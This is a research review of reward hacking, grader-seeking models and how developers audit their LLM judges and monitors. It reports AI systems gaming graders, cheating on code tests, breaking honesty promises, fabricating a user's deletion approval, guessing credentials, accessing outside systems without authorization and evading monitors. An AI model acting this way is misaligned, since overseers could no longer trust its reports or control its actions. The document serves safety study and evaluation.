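Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a two-stage method in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. In the first stage, they trained an attacker, a copy of the language model, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model without alerting a detector. The detector used the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a response was genuinely good. They trained it mainly on the attacker's latest exploits, but kept including older ones it had missed so that it wouldn't forget them.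 After a warm-up period, they updated the detector only when the attacker was getting past it.

In the second stage, they froze the detector and trained the real policy on a modified reward:

reward = reward-model score × A^γ

Here A is the detector's estimate that the response is genuine, and γ controls how sharply the reward falls as A falls. In a test on high-scoring responses, A averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with A = 0.21 keeps about 4%.

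The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. In one comparison, the researchers retrained the reward model on the attacker's responses instead of using the detector.

| Measure | Before training | No defense | Retrained reward model | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Cheating on code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Average response length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |

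The detector nearly eliminated the increase in sycophancy and cut cheating on code tests by about two thirds. The policy trained with the detector also solved slightly more programming problems than the one trained without a defense (38.4% compared with 37.1%). But it still cheated almost five times as often as before training.

Beigi and colleagues argue that they can safely freeze the detector because it has already faced an attacker trained to evade it, while ordinary training puts it under milder pressure. There is some reason to doubt this, because the two rewards are similar. The attacker's reward included the reward-model score plus a multiple of log A. The logarithm of the real policy's reward is log(score) + γ log A, so the real policy also gains by raising A, whether through better answers or better evasion. A longer training run or a more capable policy might find exploits that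 the attacker never tried. The researchers criticize a retrained reward model as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, but a frozen detector has the same limitation.

The detector's error rates also depend on the test. On one set of responses to programming tasks, it misclassified 5.6% of one class and 5.2% of the other. Those error rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.89, but the paper reports 0.84 in another test of code gaming, so the two tests must have used different responses, some harder to classify than others. The detector may also have partly learned to recognize where a response came from, because the genuine responses in the main comparison came from the preference data, while an attacker produced the exploits.

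### From fooling one judge to pleasing any judge

A policy might learn only the weaknesses of the judge it trained against, or it might learn a more general strategy of working out what the current judge rewards and supplying it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader (any automated process that scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A policy can earn high rewards without such beliefs, as in the blind-spot example with the false test reports.

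Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that pursues its grader's approval behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about the grader and measured whether the models' behavior changed.

The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers that presented a false claim as fact. One set of documents might describe a grader that gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks. The documents described only what the grader rewarded, never how AI models behaved, so that the models would have no behavior to copy. The researchers didn't put the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might detect the test and choose whatever the testers seemed to want.

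A single false belief still leaves the result ambiguous, as OpenAI explains in its own post on the project. If a model starts using double quotation marks after learning that its grader likes them, it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones, and the other learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

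R(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − R(grader prefers single, users prefer double)

where R is the share of programs in which the model uses double quotation marks. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. In other versions, the grader's opponent was OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European law on coding style.

Differences in percentages are hard to compare when a behavior is very common or very rare, so for most of the analysis the researchers converted each rate p to log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], before subtracting.

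### Models built to please a grader

The researchers first checked the method on three model organisms, versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model followed the authority it had learned to please whenever that authority disagreed with another.

They then tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit flaws in tests. When they swapped the two beliefs, the unmodified model's behavior shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 for the reward-hacking version. Learning to cheat on tests had evidently also made the model more responsive to a grader's preferences on matters unrelated to cheating, such as code style.

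In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic had found a related kind of generalization in a model with a hidden objective. They trained the model on synthetic documents describing systematic errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors that it had encountered only in the documents. Its behavior therefore reflected a broader tendency to produce whatever reward models scored highly, not just the exploits it had practiced.

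The attacker built by Beigi and colleagues also misbehaved more on tasks it hadn't trained on. Training it only to cheat on code raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it only on sycophancy raised its rate of cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%. This is weaker evidence of a general motive to please graders. The sycophancy test measures whether a model sticks to correct answers when a user disagrees, so a model could also do worse because training had made it less confident or competent.

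These experiments show that a model that learns to please judges can also do so in cases it wasn't trained on. They can't establish how often ordinary training produces this habit, because the researchers deliberately selected for exploitation or for pleasing a particular authority.

### Evidence from ordinary training runs

Højmark and colleagues also tested several stages of the reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities, included no safety training, and wasn't designed to produce reward-seeking. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less between versions. This makes it less likely that later versions sided with the grader more simply because they had absorbed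 all the false documents better.

The researchers then tested models that had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete their coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often they broke it, depending on what the documents had taught them about the grader.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
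| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, or from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. With about 300 samples per figure, chance can't explain a difference this large. But the late version already broke promises at about the same rate before it read the documents, so they didn't teach it to do so. The main effect came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

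The late version's 9% would look like a success in an ordinary evaluation. Even if a judge labeled every episode correctly, the developer could be wrong to conclude that the model had become honest, because its honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted. Training can have a similar limitation if it changes only the model's beliefs about which behavior earns reward in a particular setting. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training generalized worse when a model was more aware of its graders.

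Reading a model's reasoning reveals only some of its actions aimed at the grader. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained such actions without mentioning a grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that an activation detector found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, although the prompts didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. Signs of awareness don't establish that the model was trying to please the grader. For Claude Fable 5, however, Anthropic found that reducing the influence of the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward.

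In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 did not show the same trend as o3. Its training may have differed from o3's in ways that matter, or the false documents may not have influenced its behavior strongly enough. Højmark and colleagues found that even their own models often failed to recall the new beliefs in some tests. For now, the o3 result is good evidence that ordinary capability training can increase reward-seeking, but not that it always does.

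The o3 experiment also concerns graders in general. Its documents described an automated code grader used in training with checkable answers, not a language model that looks for deception in a transcript. A model might learn to satisfy one kind of grader and respond differently to the other. The researchers limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' misbehavior as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to a general motivation to perform well in training and evaluation.

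### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Even if no reward mentions the grader, reward-seeking could spread through the trait hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues describe. Working out what the grader rewards also helps on more tasks than narrower strategies do. Suppose a policy trains for 10,000 episodes, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, and each kind has its own exploitable flaw. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in at most 100 episodes, while reasoning about the grader could earn it in all 10,000. If all the episodes covered one kind of task, the narrow trick could also earn reward in every episode.

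*Physics of RL* turns this reasoning into a mathematical toy model, in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Enough diversity can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold reduction in the initial rate multiplies the diversity needed by a roughly constant factor.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a paper led by van der Weij, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research similarly predict that more varied training with the same amount of computing power favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. They base this prediction on their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research reports that they verified the framework's account of how traits spread on several training setups. That supports the account, but it doesn't establish that varied training made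 o3 a reward-seeker.

If the prediction is right, training on more kinds of episodes with several different judges would favor a policy that identifies which judge it is facing and adapts to it. This is a problem for developers because the same variety is an obvious way to discourage a policy from exploiting one judge. A trick that fools only that judge would earn less. Højmark and colleagues point out that a policy that adapts to each judge would be hard to train away, because as long as it predicts the judge correctly, it earns the same reward as a policy that behaves well for the intended reasons.

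## How developers and evaluators use and check judges

In most of the training experiments, researchers had some way to find out whether the judge was right, but developers preparing a model for release usually have none. They combine verdicts from simulated scenarios, training episodes and everyday use, then check some of them by hand. These checks are much better at finding false alarms than misses, and several recent problems were found in other ways.

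### Anthropic's behavioral audit

Anthropic calls its automated behavioral audit the most comprehensive alignment test it runs. The audit works much like Petri, with one model investigating the target and another judging the transcript. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. The April 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview had 2,300 sessions and about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on that model's system card. Some sessions now give the target real tools on isolated computers. Others continue real sessions from inside Anthropic in which a model did something destructive or reckless.

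The judge scores nearly every transcript on several dozen dimensions, so even a conversation about personal finance gets scores for sexual content and political propaganda. This can reveal behavior that nobody expected in a scenario, but it also makes the averages insensitive to rare behavior. If only 1% of the scenarios could bring out a certain behavior, and a new model scored 9 in all of them where the old one scored 1, the average would rise by just 0.08 points.

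Mythos 5 was the judge in the audit of Mythos 5.1. It was also an investigator, as was a version of it without safeguards. Claude models therefore ran the scenarios, responded to them and scored the results, so a weakness they share could affect all three roles. For the model comparisons published with Petri 2.0, Anthropic had used judges from three companies: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

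Anthropic checks its judges for favoritism by telling them that Claude wrote a transcript and measuring whether the score improves. *Section 4b*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports an effect of less than 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and a larger one for Haiku 4.5. Mythos 5.1 was also slightly lenient toward transcripts labeled as Claude's, the first model since Opus 4.7 to show this. That doesn't affect its own audit, which Mythos 5 judged, but it would matter if Mythos 5.1 judged later models. The test measures only the effect of the label, so it would miss a judge's preference for Claude's way of writing that didn't depend on being told who the author was.

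Anthropic lists seven potential blind spots in the audit:

- Simulated scenarios may unfold differently from real ones.
- Flaws in the test computers may reveal that the situation is a test.
- The audit has limited coverage of very long tasks.
- The investigator plays any other AI agents, which may behave differently in practice.
- Most conversations are in English.
- The audit doesn't look for subtle misalignment after a user has broken through a model's safeguards.
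- It has too few tasks that are impossible to complete without breaking a rule.

All seven concern the scenarios rather than the risk that a judge misreads a transcript. Anthropic also had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 found the draft accurate but noted that the list omitted thin coverage of some rare, serious behaviors. Anthropic replied that some behaviors are so rare that no feasible number of sessions could characterize them. For example, a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 sessions has about a one-in-three chance of appearing in 4,100 sessions.

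Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure in the audit (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). By then the company had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents, according to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a separate section on impossible tasks in the November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

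A developer shouldn't rely on the audit's overall score alone, because a model can score well overall and still be weak in one area. In separate tests of models as coding and computer-use agents, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model it evaluated. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards that apply in its products.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons for thinking that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One is the alignment assessment, which uses automated judges. If those judges missed the same subtle behavior every time, running more sessions would make the argument look stronger than it is.

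### Screening training and everyday use

Anthropic also uses language-model classifiers to search training episodes for particular kinds of misbehavior. The table gives the share of episodes flagged during the training of Mythos 5.1 and earlier models. Each row covers environments that allow a reasonably fair comparison.

| Behavior | Mythos 5.1 | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating that earned reward, in coding tasks | 0.06% | 0.12–0.44% |
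| Lying about its own work | 0.18% | 0.16–0.59% |
| Misusing credentials | None | Under 0.01% |

Anthropic designed the classifiers for lying and credential misuse to flag only clear-cut cases, so the rates are probably too low. Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of lying, at 0.59%. The newer model's rate of 0.18% could mean that it lies about 70% less, or that a smaller share of its lies are clear-cut. To find out which, Anthropic would need to label some of the episodes that the classifier did not flag.

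The reported rate of cheating also depends on the definition. The figures include only attempts that earned reward, and attempts of any kind were far more common. In environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, the judge flagged attempts in roughly 20–28% of each model's episodes. Anthropic doesn't compare attempts between models that trained in different environments, partly because the same act can be acceptable in one context and wrong in another.

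Reading transcripts helped Anthropic find a problem that was hard to define for its classifiers. Early in the training run, staff noticed that some computer-use tasks rewarded destructive actions, such as guessing credentials on login screens. They built a new test from tasks that didn't have this flaw in training, and every Claude model they tested tried to guess the credentials every time. Mythos 5.1 did something more serious in about 20% of attempts. An audit of all the computer-use environments then found that about half either rewarded hacking or made it easy. Anthropic removed these environments from future runs until it could fix them.

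Those environments had passed an earlier quality check, but the models used were too weak to find some of the hacks. Anthropic later improved the process but didn't recheck them. A judge validated on an older model's episodes can go out of date in the same way. Anthropic has since found that weaker models can find more of the hacks if they get much more computing time and better instructions.

After training, Anthropic monitors how its staff use the model. It found Fable 5.1, the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model fabricated a quotation of the user giving it.

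The monitoring found no sandbagging or long-term strategic deception. Finding no invented quotations would be stronger evidence of their absence, because a judge can check quotations against the user's actual messages but cannot check for sandbagging that way. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing a hidden side task without detection, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

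OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's four automated layers of detection: activation detectors, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond to what these find. Layering lets a developer check everything with a detector that needs little compute and run the more compute-intensive ones only on suspicious cases. But if each layer receives only what the previous one flagged, later layers can't recover a case that an earlier one missed. If each of three such layers catches 90% of the misbehavior that reaches it, together they catch 73%, assuming independent errors.

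Everyday use can also reveal behavior that earlier tests missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI paused access after the model failed in ways that pre-release evaluations had not captured. It then built new evaluations from those failures and began monitoring whole trajectories before restoring limited access.

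### Looking for misses

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses deliberately over-sensitive automated reviewers, and staff then remove the false alarms by hand. The final list should contain few false alarms, but it can't show how many cases the automated reviewers missed.

The most direct way to measure misses is to draw a random sample of the passed episodes and have people read them. For rare misbehavior, the sample has to be very large. If people read n passed episodes and find no misbehavior, the 95% upper limit on the share they could have overlooked is about

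3/n

Suppose a judge reads a million episodes and people confirm 200 of its flags. They then read 3,000 of the passed episodes and find no misbehavior. The upper limit on the rate of misbehavior among passed episodes is then 0.1%, or about 1,000 missed cases, so the judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from 17% to 100%. To show that it was at least 80%, people would have to read about 60,000 passed episodes without finding any misbehavior, and they would have to be able to recognize it when they saw it.

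Sampling some episodes more heavily than others can reduce the work of checking a judge. If the judge gives scores, people can read a larger share of the episodes just below the cut-off and a smaller share of the rest, then weight the results to match the full set. This finds near misses efficiently but does little to find misbehavior that the judge gives the lowest possible score, such as an agent's clock tampering in METR's data, which received a suspicion score of 0.

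Both large developers report some reading of transcripts beyond those their judges flagged. For the Mythos 5.1 assessment, experts at Anthropic read hundreds of transcripts, sampled in various ways. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among the checks on its monitoring system. Such audits can reveal misses if they include episodes that the judges passed. A few hundred transcripts are enough to find common problems, but by the formula above, 300 clean ones would rule out only problems that affect more than about 1% of episodes.

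OpenAI also tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, where the correct label is known. Good results on these tests don't show how many cases a monitor misses elsewhere. In March 2026, OpenAI said an earlier monitor had performed perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes. But the company could not yet confidently measure how much its monitoring missed in open-ended real use, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported.

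People can also compare the judge's flags with reports from an independent source. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method used at OpenAI in which a model examines users' responses to find cases where the assistant did something wrong. An angry correction from a user can point to a failure that no rubric describes. The method is less suited to detecting successful deception, because a user who believes a lie has no reason to object.

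Some misbehavior goes undetected because no judge is run on the transcript. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access.

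Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff found the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

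Finding all four is encouraging, but four cases can't establish high sensitivity. Even if they were a random sample of all such incidents, a search that caught only 40% would find all four about 2.5% of the time, so the 95% interval for sensitivity extends down to about 40%. The four incidents may also be easier to find than average, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The other 472 million transcripts never reached the second stage.

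METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) found a similar gap at OpenAI. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, tested the company's monitoring for three weeks and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. A benchmark of labeled transcripts could not have exposed either problem, because it tests a judge only on the transcripts the judge receives.

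### When the model recognizes a test

A model may behave well only because it realizes it is being tested. For example, o3's honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted. In such cases, even a correct label is a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

There is some direct evidence that this happens. Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that represents Opus 4.6's sense of being tested, then repeated the behavioral audit. Some kinds of misaligned behavior increased modestly, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, while other evaluations changed little, according to the system card passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

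For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to make the scenarios less obviously artificial. Staff added more concrete background to the seed instructions, and a classifier checked each of the auditor's messages and sent back implausible ones for rewriting. On Claude models, the two changes together produced a median reduction of 47.3% in signs that the target recognized the test, compared with 21.7% for the new seeds alone and 37.2% for the classifier alone. Anthropic measured only suspicions that the target expressed, so it could not determine the effect on unexpressed ones.

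The changes also made several models less likely to take drastic action on their own initiative. When Anthropic staff read the transcripts, they found that some models never noticed the opportunity to misbehave, which came later and among mundane details in the more realistic scenarios. This likely explains the drop. A judge would correctly pass those episodes, but a developer who looked only at the scores might wrongly conclude that the models had chosen to behave well.

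*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured realism by showing a judge two transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asking it to pick out the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the audit for the real transcript. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, the rate would be 50%.

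The researchers used five scenarios in which a coding agent had to fix a bug. One of the required tests was impossible to pass, and the user had told the agent not to change the tests. They ran each scenario ten times with the ordinary auditor and ten times with an auditor that could copy from a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The library raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

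The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated about as often in the more realistic audits as in the ordinary ones. Recognizing the test may not have affected its behavior in these scenarios. But at 32.8% the judge could still usually spot the audit, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behavior only when it is nearly certain whether it is in a test. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic versions, but the margin of error was large. Sonnet 4.5 was also the auditor, the judge of realism and the judge of cheating, so the experiment depended heavily on one model's judgments.

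Some scenarios look like tests no matter what surrounds them. In one, the target learns that it is about to be shut down and has a chance to prevent the shutdown. The library alone left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate to 15.0%, and then adding the library raised it only to 19.3%. This is a particular problem for alignment testing, because the behaviors that worry developers most tend to require unusual situations.

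The realism judge also made errors. When Sonnet 4.5 rated single transcripts, it sometimes confidently labeled real coding sessions as tests. It also tended to pick the harmful conversations as tests when it compared real conversations with each other, a bias that was weaker in Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison data were narrow too. One set consisted of 25 of the first author's own coding sessions, which had lower stakes than a typical audit, so the judge could often have guessed correctly by choosing the more dramatic transcript as the test.

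According to Anthropic, the third version of Petri has an add-on called Dish that runs tests with the target's real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it. This could matter well beyond Anthropic, because the UK's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using simulations of deployment alongside fixed evaluations, monitoring and adversarial audits.

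Judges can also be run on transcripts of real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* draws on about 8,600 real coding transcripts. An agent doing a real task isn't being tested, although it may suspect that it is. But nobody planted the misbehavior, so the correct labels aren't known in advance, and the judge's errors are harder to measure than on a constructed benchmark.

### Choosing methods by their scores

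A judge's verdicts can influence a model even if they never enter its reward. Developers try different training methods and keep the model that the judge scores best, which is also a form of optimization against the judge.

Suppose several training methods leave the true rate of misbehavior at 10%, but one of them makes the misbehavior subtler, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%. With no false alarms, the judge flags 5% of that model's episodes and 9% of the others'. A better method lowers the true rate to 7% and leaves the sensitivity at 90%, so the judge flags 6.3% of episodes. A developer who picked the model with the lowest flagged rate would choose the one with subtler misbehavior over the one that misbehaved less.

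Some methods also look better by chance. If 20 equally good methods each had an underlying flagged rate of 10%, and the developer tested each on 400 episodes, the lowest measured rate would average about 7% through luck alone. With 1,000 methods, it would average about 5%. The number of candidates could become very large when AI agents can propose, run and compare training methods by themselves. Testing the winner on fresh episodes removes the advantage it gained by luck, but not the advantage of producing misbehavior that is harder for that judge to detect.

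A separate audit with different scenarios and a different judge gives some protection. Anthropic says that, except where marked, none of the evaluations in its alignment assessment use the same tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs as training. A model that has learned the quirks of one training environment should gain little from them in the audit. The protection is incomplete if the judges share weaknesses, because a policy trained against one judge can also fool judges it wasn't trained against.

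An audit also loses some of its independence each time a developer acts on its results. If a candidate model does badly, the developer changes the training and runs the audit again, and after enough rounds the audit has become part of how the model is selected. Measures of realism have the same problem. Kissane and colleagues found the realism win rate the most useful of their three measures for improving an audit step by step. An auditor improved this way gets better at producing episodes that the judge rates as realistic, but the target model may still detect cues that the judge misses.
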